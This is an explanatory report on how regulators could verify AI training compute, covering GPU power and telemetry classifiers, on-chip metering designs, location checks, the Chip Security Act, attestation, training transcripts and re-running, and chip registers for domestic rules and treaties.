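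Measurements on single GPUs have identified training accurately. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), the researchers clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before. The clearest sign of training was the drop in power when the chip adjusted the model's weights. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) reports similar accuracy, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%, for classifiers that combine several signals from the chip itself.

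*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a different method that needs no examples of training. The software learns what the operator's permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. On one H200, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden within inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised false alarms on 0.6% of five-second recordings made while the chip was generating text and 0.1% of those made while it was idle. However, the test model had only 168 million weights, and a single GPU doesn't have to wait for others as it would in a cluster.

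The method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, which a verifier would quickly notice. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the verifier was making the recording, the software could later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

Continuous monitoring of the H200 raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would raise about 27,000 a day. But this estimate is based on a single alarm, and the true average could plausibly be anywhere from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. A verifier could investigate only when many GPUs raised alarms together, because a large training run uses many GPUs at once. Kimpson's experiment couldn't test this because it used only one GPU.

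## On-chip telemetry and location checks

Accelerators also measure their own activity, in more detail than an outside power meter can. Nvidia's GPUs contain *performance counters*, circuits that record how busy each part of the chip is. Engineers use them to find slow code and failing hardware, and they call the resulting stream of measurements *telemetry*. Nvidia's *Profiling*, a chapter of the manual for its monitoring software, and Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* list dozens of readings. These matter most for estimating training compute:

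| Reading | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Tensor activity | share of clock cycles in which the circuits for matrix arithmetic were working |
| Memory activity | share of cycles in which data moved to or from the chip's memory |
| Link traffic | bytes sent to and from other GPUs and the rest of the server |
| Clock speed | cycles per second |
| Power and energy | current draw, and total use since someone last reloaded the driver |
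| Temperature | heat in the processor and the memory |

By default, the software records average chip activity over each second. A tensor activity of 20% could mean that a fifth of the chip's processing units worked the whole time, or that all of them worked a fifth of the time. In either case, the reading doesn't show which program was running.

Only administrators can read the detailed counters unless they give other users permission. According to Nvidia's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, the company introduced this restriction after researchers found in 2018 that the counters could leak information. In practice, the owner of the chips or the cloud company decides who sees the data. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six cloud companies for *Governing Through the Cloud*. Some cloud companies log chip and memory activity in addition to the usual power and network readings, but they normally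 can't inspect a customer's code or data.

### Adding up the operations

The counters can give a fairly direct estimate of how much arithmetic a chip has done:

> operations = tensor activity × operations per cycle × clock speed × time

An example in Nvidia's manual shows why the formula has to include clock speed. A test program kept the matrix circuits of an A100 busy about 93% of the time. The chip's peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 93% of it would be 290 trillion. The program achieved 253 trillion, 13% less, probably because the chip was running below its advertised clock speed. Numerical precision can cause a bigger error. An H100 performs twice as many operations per cycle at 8 bits as at 16, so its matrix circuits can be equally busy in two programs while one performs twice as many operations.

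A single chip's operation count is of little use to a regulator, because an H100 at 40% utilization would need about 800 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Someone has to add up the readings from thousands of chips over weeks or months.

Developers also replace failed chips during a training run, and reloading the driver resets the energy reading to zero. An accurate log therefore has to be stored outside the chips and follow the run from one set of chips to the next. Companies already have software for part of this. Nvidia's *GPU Profiling Metrics* describes a system that automatically combines the readings for each chip, server and workload. But a developer may restart one training run as dozens of separate workloads, and only the developer's own records connect them.

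Even an exact count of the operations that chips perform doesn't show whether they trained one model, several or none. In 90 days at 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s perform 3.1×10^25 operations. If they all trained one model, it would be at about three times the European threshold. If they trained ten models of equal size, each would be below a third of the threshold, and if they ran a chatbot, they would train no new model. Traffic on the links between chips can help distinguish these cases, because chips that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job. It helps much less when a developer pre-trains a model at one site and does the reinforcement learning at another.

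Heim, Fist and colleagues call this kind of estimate *compute accounting*. They point out that a total is useful even if nobody knows what the chips were doing, because it is an upper bound for any single workload. If a customer's chips performed 8×10^24 operations in total, no single run on them can have exceeded 10^25.

Counters also include operations that the European counting rules exclude, such as calculations repeated to save memory, which can raise the total by a third. An auditor could use counters to catch a developer that reported only a tenth of its true training compute, but not to settle a dispute about a model close to a threshold.

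### Recognizing training

To separate training from other work, researchers have built *workload classifiers*, programs that learn to recognize different kinds of computing from telemetry. Policy papers often cite an accuracy of 95%. Ansari describes this as accuracy in identifying AI training, but the experiment that produced the figure tested something else.

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used data from 3,430 deep learning jobs on a supercomputer at MIT to test how well classifiers could identify the neural network in each job. They took seven readings from each GPU, covering utilization, memory, temperature and power. They cut each recording into 100 or 1,000 pieces, calculated the average or the variation within each piece, and gave the results to standard learning algorithms. The best classifiers were right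 more than 95% of the time, compared with 90% for an earlier method that used only part of each recording.

The data came from cooperative users on old hardware. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain that the researchers ran and labelled the jobs themselves, using 26 variants of ten network designs on Nvidia's V100 chips. All the labelled jobs were training runs, so the 95% figure does not show how often a classifier would mistake inference or a climate simulation for training. The figure may also be too high for the task it does measure. Weiss and colleagues split 19,481 GPU recordings into training and test sets, apparently without keeping recordings from the same job in the same set. If so, the classifier may have seen near-copies of some test recordings during training.

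A newer experiment does test whether a classifier can tell training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari took nine readings a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200:

| Type of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867 | image classifiers, language models with up to 70 billion weights |
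| Inference | 352 | chatbots, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing |

The researchers' classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using half-minute recordings. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the other work. When the researchers tested it on a GPU model they had left out of its examples, it was still right at least 99% of the time on ordinary workloads. This accuracy has a physical basis, because the extra arithmetic needed to adjust the weights makes training use roughly three times as much energy per token as inference.

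The experiments used at most eight GPUs at a time, far fewer than in a frontier cluster. With 10,000 GPUs serving customers, the same false-alarm rate would mean about 310 were wrongly flagged at any moment, so a regulator would again have to look for many chips flagged together.

These classifiers become less accurate when someone disguises a job, and Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the readings pass through software the operator controls. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes measuring a GPU's timing and memory behavior instead of trusting its counters. This provides statistical evidence that the chip is busy, but a regulator would still need a reliable meter to measure total computation.

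### Three designs for a reliable meter

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter into an accelerator:

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | cheapest, because the circuits are already there | engineers designed them for debugging, not for security |
| Licensing blocks | thousands of copies, so the system doesn't depend on one part | each block is exposed on the chip, with no protected boundary |
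| Separate guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | easier to protect physically | a single point of failure, with an unknown effect on speed |

The H100's counters already track operations, memory access, link traffic and power. Chip designers could add circuits that compare these readings with a maximum set by a licence. Ansari thinks this would suit domestic regulation of companies that cooperate, but considers it the weakest of the three against a hostile owner.

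James Petrie proposed *licensing blocks*, which work like prepaid electricity meters. A regulator issues a digitally signed licence with an allowance of computation. Each block checks the signature and subtracts from the allowance as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the block switches off the small piece of the chip it controls, and the chip stops working properly. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

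Suppose a regulator gives each of 5,000 H100s an allowance of 10^21 operations, which lasts about 29 days at 40% utilization. Together the chips can perform 5×10^24 operations, so they can't reach the European threshold before the owner asks for more. This limit holds whatever the chips are doing. Once the regulator has renewed the allowances a few times, though, it again needs to know whether all the work went into one model.

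*FlexHEG*, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, adds a second processor next to the AI chip and seals both in a protective enclosure. All instructions and data to or from the AI chip pass through this *guarantee processor*, which can count operations and enforce limits. Its designers also want it to avoid counting the same work twice. They recommend building it from open-source security designs so outsiders can check how it works. Nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and say strong physical protection could take several years to develop.

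None of these meters is ready. Ansari classifies on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and cites an assessment that found no working prototypes. Onni Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari also cites, estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such hardware. Another 4 years would then pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If companies had started in December 2026, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

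If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 2.4×10^23 after five and a half years, and 77 H100s could train it in 90 days. Older chips without meters would also remain in use. The sales trend implies that manufacturers had sold about 39 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, enough for roughly 1,200 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the baseline. If sales keep growing as they have, those chips will soon be a small share of the total, but they will still be able to train models.

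### Locating a chip by signal timing

Location checks are much closer to practical use. In a *ping-based* check, a server at a known location sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the round-trip time. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 km through fiber, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds is at most about 400 km away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. An investigator can narrow down the chip's location by combining measurements from several servers.

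Location checks need little new hardware. According to research that Ansari cites, a network of several dozen servers could be enough, and setting it up and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. The H100 already has a secure area that could sign the chip's answers to those servers.

Location checks would improve a count of chips by country. If a Malaysian company imported 10,000 GPUs and only 6,000 responded to a location check from Malaysia, investigators would know which 4,000 to look for, although some of those might just be broken or switched off. The results could also replace some of the guesswork in estimates of smuggling.

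A chip's location doesn't show who is using it or what for. A location check at Colossus 1 would have given the same result before and after SpaceX leased the site to Anthropic. Chips in Malaysia that are rented to a Chinese company would also pass a check, because they are where their owner says they are.

CSET's 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assesses five kinds of location check. Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner. The researchers asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable:

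| Method | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | yes |
| Mail-in inspection | no |
| Video inspection | no |
| Inventory software | no |
| Geolocation by ping | yes |
| Geolocation by GPS or network connections | no |

The rejected methods all fell short on security, and some were also hard to verify or too inaccurate. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks did. This result depends on assumptions about smuggling that nobody can check directly. CSET recommends ping-based checks as the main method, with inspections to follow up suspicious cases. It expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

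Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor GPUs at several data centers and could help to locate chips. It collects each GPU's serial number and the server's public internet address, along with power use, tensor activity and link traffic. Nvidia told Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling. An internet address is weaker evidence of location than signal timing because it identifies a network connection rather than a place. Smugglers also have no reason to use Fleet Intelligence, which covers only the machines that customers enroll.

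### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check compulsory for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main provisions:

- Within a year of the law's enactment, the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them.
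- The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Commerce decides which to require.
- By the same deadline, Commerce must write a rule on reporting chips whose mechanisms fail to confirm that they haven't been diverted.
- Commerce has two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and may then take up to two more to require them.

Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the inspections don't have to be random and that the deadlines are too long. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days for the basic requirement. If the current version became law in December 2026, basic checks could start as late as December 2027 and stronger ones as late as December 2030. The requirement applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it wouldn't help count chips inside the United States.

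The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, disputes this. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

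Foster wants the bill to pass, so this account isn't neutral. But CSET independently considers ping-based checks viable, so calling them infeasible is hard to defend. It is fairer to call them untested, because a method that works in principle can still be unreliable across hundreds of thousands of chips behind company firewalls. The bill also allows audits and company attestations, so Commerce could comply without pings.

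The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is inclusion in the annual defense bill. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the defense bill, and Beijing objected that they threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In November senators were still considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills for inclusion. Tim Scott's endorsement in early December, relayed by Political Wire, improved the act's prospects, but Congress had not yet enacted it.

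Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. That would go well beyond location checks and bring American law closer to Petrie's licensing blocks.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Rahman and Tajdari argue that telemetry protects privacy because it measures physical effects, such as heat and power, and never includes a model's weights or training data. This is an advantage over inspecting a developer's code, but physical readings can still reveal information about a model's design. A developer might consider the design of its next model one of its most valuable secrets. Weiss and colleagues identified which of many neural networks a GPU was working on from just seven readings. Gargiulo and Kulp also cite research that recovered the structure of neural networks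 from the magnetic fields around GPUs.

Regulators could reduce this risk by collecting less detail. A cluster of 32,500 GPUs that takes nine readings a second from each chip produces about 25 billion readings a day. To check a compute threshold, a regulator needs only the total and some assurance that the developer calculated it correctly. The detailed readings could stay in the data center, although an auditor would then have to trust the software that adds them up. Heim, Fist and colleagues recommend that cloud companies explain clearly in their terms of service what data they collect and how they store and use it.

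A location register listing chips' serial numbers, addresses and users would help export-control officials, but a thief or a foreign military could also use it to find the most valuable chips. The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to keep such records without requiring it to.

Hardware that can switch chips off also creates a security risk, because whoever controls the licences could shut down a foreign data center. Anyone who stole a signing key could do the same, and a licence server failure could have the same effect. Ansari expects many governments to reject chips that another country can disable. FlexHEG's designers suggest requiring several governments to approve a licence, which would make it harder for one country to use the system against another. It would also let each of those governments, or a majority bloc of them, block a training run.

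## Workload attestation

A regulator can use a chip's readings only if it can trust the chip. *Remote attestation* lets hardware produce a signed statement of what it is and what software it is running, which someone elsewhere can check. Cloud customers already use it as part of *confidential computing*, which keeps their code and data encrypted or walled off so that the cloud company can't read them. The H100 was the first Nvidia GPU to support confidential computing.

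Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, describe how an H100 attests:

1. **Key.** During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. **Measurement.** As the chip starts up, it computes a *hash* of its firmware and security settings. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit.
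3. **Signature.** The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip puts the number into a report with 64 measurement records and signs it with a key that its certificate vouches for. The random number stops anyone from passing off an old report as new.
4. **Check.** The verifier confirms that the certificates lead back to Nvidia, that Nvidia hasn't revoked them, and that the signature is valid. It then compares the hashes with those Nvidia publishes for approved firmware and drivers.

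### What current chips can attest

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything the result of such a check contains: the GPU's model and unique identifier, its driver and firmware versions, whether secure startup and debugging are on, and whether the hashes matched. The result doesn't include the number of operations performed or the identity of the model being trained.

The processor that controls the GPU can attest some of the remaining software. Intel offers a service that combines evidence from a protected virtual machine with evidence from the GPU. A verifier can then confirm that a particular software package started on a genuine chip. But the same training program can train a tiny model for an hour or a huge one for months, so identifying the program doesn't reveal the amount of training. Applying a compute threshold requires knowing the total computation used to train one model, across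 every chip and every restart.

Early versions also covered too few chips. When Gu and colleagues studied the H100, Nvidia had disabled confidential computing for workloads spanning several GPUs. Its Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, protects a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat calls it the first platform to do so. Network cards and the switches between GPUs can also attest their own identity and firmware, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. But Reflection's Beam run occupied 96 racks, and a verifier with a valid report from each would need other evidence that they were all training one model.

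Another problem with confidential computing is that it protects a customer from the company that owns the hardware, whereas a regulator needs protection from the customer. In the setup that Nvidia recommends for AI labs with dedicated machines, the lab's own software and administrators "remain trusted", even though the lab is the party that regulators would use a threshold to check.

Ansari writes that protected hardware might eventually attest, among other things, that total training compute stayed below a threshold, but judges that this kind of attestation still needs research and development.

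### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes using attested firmware to identify training runs. At random moments, each chip's firmware would save a copy of the part of the model's weights in that chip's memory to the owner's storage. It would also record a hash of the copy where the owner can't change it. Because training determines the weights almost completely, the hash serves as a fingerprint of the run.

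The developer would keep a *training transcript* of each run, containing the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints. An inspector would pick chips at random, read their hashes, and ask for the transcript of the run that produced the matching weights. A genuine transcript shows how much computation the run had used when the chip saved the snapshot.

Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s passes a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and secretly carries on to 2×10^25. Only snapshots from the second half are evidence, because the run was still legal before that. Shavit assumes that chips work at full speed, which makes a run harder to find because it needs fewer of them. The second half then takes about 115,000 chip-days. If the company finishes it within 30 days, it uses about 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of its fleet. With one snapshot per chip every ten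 days on average, 95% of those chips will have saved at least one. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence, and finding at least one such chip with 90% probability takes

ln(0.10) ÷ ln(1 − 0.036) ≈ 63 chips a month.

The number of inspections needed grows with the world's computing power. For 10 million H100s, Shavit calculates about 77,000 a year. The roughly 39 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2026 would require about 300,000. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit suggests, this would take about 300 inspectors, slightly more than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

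Shavit's paper proposes a design but didn't test it on any model, so nobody has measured the overhead. Pausing for snapshots could slow training. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a run on 32,500 chips would have a snapshot about every 27 seconds. If each one froze the whole run for a second, training would take almost 4% longer. The firmware would also have to recognize which part of memory holds the weights. Shavit found no straightforward way to tell training apart from other heavy computing, so some chips would need an exemption.

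The scheme works only if the firmware and the chip's keys can be trusted. Shavit doubts that either can withstand a well-resourced owner with unlimited physical access, so inspectors would also look for signs of tampering.

A developer could still try to report one long run as several short ones, each below the threshold. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a verifier can reproduce. That rule is too strict for developers who legitimately build on existing models, so their transcripts would have to include the earlier training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly suggests requiring a declared training history for any model used for large-scale inference.

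### Testing whether a transcript is true

Shavit left open how to verify a transcript without repeating the entire run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) offers a partial answer called *proof of training data*. A transcript has to be *faithful*, meaning the declared training produces the declared checkpoints. It also has to be *unique*, meaning the developer couldn't feasibly have constructed a different transcript that ends in the same weights.

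A verifier can check with little compute whether a training transcript is faithful, because a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. If the transcript lists certain documents between the sixth and seventh checkpoints, the model should suddenly predict those documents better at the seventh. The verifier needs to test only about 1% of the data.

A hash of the entire dataset determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one document would change both, so a developer can't choose data to fit a finished model.

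Choi and colleagues calculate that these tests add 1.3% to the computation used in training. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens. This takes 6.5×10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the European threshold. They also found the memorization effect in published models with up to a billion weights. It was clearer in larger models but seemed to fade towards the end of training.

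The memorization test is better suited to catching developers who exaggerate than those who evade a threshold. A developer who claims to have used data they never used will fail it. But a developer trying to stay below a threshold would leave data out, and a verifier can't test for documents it doesn't know about. In the experiments, the test missed undeclared data. Re-running the affected part of training detected it, even when the extra data made up only 5% of that part and came from a different source. Enforcing a threshold therefore depends mainly on re-running parts of training, which takes more compute and isn't included in the 1.3%.

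The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data as it goes and nobody can fix the data's order in advance. For Beam, that would leave out roughly half to three quarters of the training compute. The verifier also has to see the developer's data, code and weights, so the developer has to trust it to keep them secret.

### Re-running a sample

To re-run a segment, the verifier loads one of the developer's checkpoints, trains on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the verifier picks *k* at random,

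> chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of segments are false, the probability that 300 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%. If 10% are false, 29 checks give the same probability. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the length of the run, but the computation they require does. If the developer saved 10,000 checkpoints during a run of 10^26 FLOP, re-running 300 segments would take 3% of the original computation, or 3×10^24 FLOP. That is almost as much as Reflection used to pre-train Beam, and would occupy about 1,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization.

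Saving fewer checkpoints makes each segment longer, so repeating one takes more computation. With 1,000 checkpoints, checking 300 segments would mean repeating 30% of the run. Saving more checkpoints reduces that work but requires more storage, and 10,000 checkpoints the size of Beam's would fill 77 petabytes.

Random sampling works well against a developer who understates its compute throughout a run, but not against a transcript that joins parts of two different runs, because only the segment at the join is false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that random checks would probably miss that segment. If one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 random checks would find it only 3% of the time. Choi and colleagues found that the weights appear to move unusually far at such a join, so a verifier should re-run suspicious segments as well as random ones.

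Re-running needs a data center that both sides trust. In Shavit's version, the developer first hands over only hashes of its transcript, then supplies the full files inside a cluster with no outside connection. The verifier learns whether the check succeeded but never sees the files. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that such a facility might need new hardware or very strict security. It adds that the information could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons in some futures where governments would want these checks.

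### Why the same calculation gives different results

A re-run is hard to compare with the original because GPUs don't always give the same answer. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. If a machine keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. GPUs add up long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how much other work is in the same batch.

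*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a language model was given the same input 1,000 times, with settings that should have removed all randomness, and produced 80 different outputs. In training, small differences build up from step to step, so two long runs on identical data end with different weights.

Checking short segments keeps the re-run weights close to the reported ones, because each re-run starts from the developer's own checkpoint. Verifiers also allow for some error, measured as the distance between the reported and re-run weights divided by how far the weights moved during the segment. A wide tolerance could let small lies through, while a narrow one could flag honest developers. The verifier also needs similar chips, which may be impossible to get if the developer designed its own.

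Software can remove much of this variation for inference. Karvonen and colleagues describe programs that give identical results whenever the model, software and chip are the same, so a verifier could look for an exact match. But they expect statistical comparisons to remain necessary because real services mix several kinds of GPU and software.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* would avoid both the re-run and the trusted data center. The developer's computer produces a mathematical proof that it did a calculation correctly, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the data or the weights. Both sides still have to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it.

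Cryptographic proofs require too much computation to be practical for training. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system took about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token of inference for Llama 2 7B, and another took 803 seconds for one pass through the 13-billion-weight version, plus 986 seconds of preparation. At the first rate, proving a pass over a trillion training tokens would take about 84 million years on one such system, and training involves about three times as much arithmetic as inference. Thousands of machines could share the work, and proving many tokens together might take less computation, but the proofs would still take far too long. Choi and colleagues rejected cryptographic proofs of training for the same reason.

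*TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes a compromise for verifying inference. The provider commits to its intermediate results cryptographically, and the verifier checks only selected layers of the model, without repeating the calculation or seeing all the results. This cut proving time by 30% and checking time by 85% compared with an earlier method that fingerprints the last layer. It is less certain than a full proof because an unchecked layer could be wrong.

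### Checking that a machine runs only inference

Some owners might want to show that their chips weren't training anything. With DiFR, a verifier can check that an answer came from the declared model. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so the provider and verifier agree on the random numbers in advance. The verifier then runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model to see whether the model would have picked the same tokens. Running a finished answer through the model is typically three to five times as efficient as generating it.

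In tests on models that included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, over 98% of the tokens matched despite the rounding differences. About 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly whether a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits. The basic method adds no work for the provider, and the researchers have released software for it. But when the tests mixed GPU types, the smallest changes to Qwen's settings became hard to distinguish from ordinary rounding.

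A correct answer doesn't reveal what else the machine was doing. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) therefore propose recording everything that enters or leaves a data center. Devices on the cables would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the originals. The verifier could later pick any hash and demand the original for a replay in a secure facility. They calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1% of the records.

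The design is meant to make the result of a hidden training run useless, though it doesn't prevent the run itself. The operator couldn't get the new model out without leaving a record, and couldn't easily use it to serve customers because its answers wouldn't match those of the declared model. The operator can watch the optical cable that carries the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaking to the verifier, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust. Guards or inspectors would still have to ensure that there are no other cables or transmitters. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification but not a working device, and estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

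If these checks worked, they would make a chip count more useful. If a company with 100,000 H100s could prove that 60,000 of them only served customers, it would have only 40,000 left for training. But reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the model uses inference to generate the attempts it learns from. A machine proven to run only declared inference could still be producing training data for a new model, so the verifier would also have to know where the outputs went.

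### Undeclared machines

Even perfect attestation shows only what a declared machine did. If a company attests every chip in its three known data centers, a verifier still can't rule out a fourth. Cankaya and colleagues leave undeclared hardware out of their design. Verification researchers treat this *completeness problem* as a separate task, and it is why a verifier still needs a list of chips.

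Shavit would start a register at the factory. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training, so inspectors could count the chips as they left the plant. Each later holder would be responsible for any missing chip until its identifier was listed in a directory under the final owner's name. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) likewise combines a global register with a chain of custody and identity checks on buyers.

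Attestation can help keep the register accurate. An owner can't count one GPU twice, because each has its own key, and a fresh signed answer proves that the chip still exists and works. A missing answer is harder to interpret, as it is with location checks.

Chips that manufacturers have already sold are the biggest gap. Epoch AI's central estimate is that China has 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, enough for about 20 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP at the baseline. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than existing chips, and adds that governments might stockpile chips before an agreement took effect or refuse to include those at military sites. An honest government would also struggle to prove to a rival that it had no hidden chips.

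### Domestic regulation and treaties

A government regulating its own companies can tolerate many of these weaknesses. It can require developers to keep checkpoints and let auditors re-run some segments, and it can punish anyone who refuses. Cloud companies and employees provide independent evidence. Between rival states, a successful deception could be worth far more than the penalty for getting caught, and neither side would willingly show the other its models.

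| Method | Domestic regulation | Treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | usable now to check chips against a register | weak if one side's company controls the keys |
| Re-running training segments | plausible for pre-training, with an auditor who can keep secrets | needs a sealed data center that both sides trust |
| Replaying declared inference | usable now for models the verifier has a copy of | also needs control of every outside connection |
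| Zero-knowledge proofs | too slow | best suited in principle, but too slow |
| Chip register with inspections | possible with existing sales records and audits | needs access to factories and sensitive sites |

The keys pose a political problem because every H100 attestation depends on Nvidia's root certificate, its list of revoked certificates and its list of approved firmware. Intel's service doesn't remove that dependence, because it forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia for checking. An American regulator can accept this, but a Chinese inspector in an American data center would have to trust an American company about chips whose internal design it keeps largely secret. Gu and colleagues had to piece together how the system works from patents, talks and experiments, and found that Nvidia's descriptions are inconsistent about which part of the chip generates the report.

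Ansari concludes that the methods treaties need most are the least mature, and rates proof of training, like workload attestation, as requiring research and development. *Beyond Training* puts methods in that category roughly 5 to 10 years from use. It also finds that 15 of 20 methods for governing inference already have a commercial technical basis, but that none is adequate against a capable state running the machines.

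Physical inspection is much closer to ready, and countries have long experience of it from nuclear arms control. Barnett suggests that rivals who couldn't agree on any way to monitor running chips could, as a last resort, switch them off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. That would be far easier to verify than the total compute used for training, but the owners would lose all their revenue from running inference on the chips.
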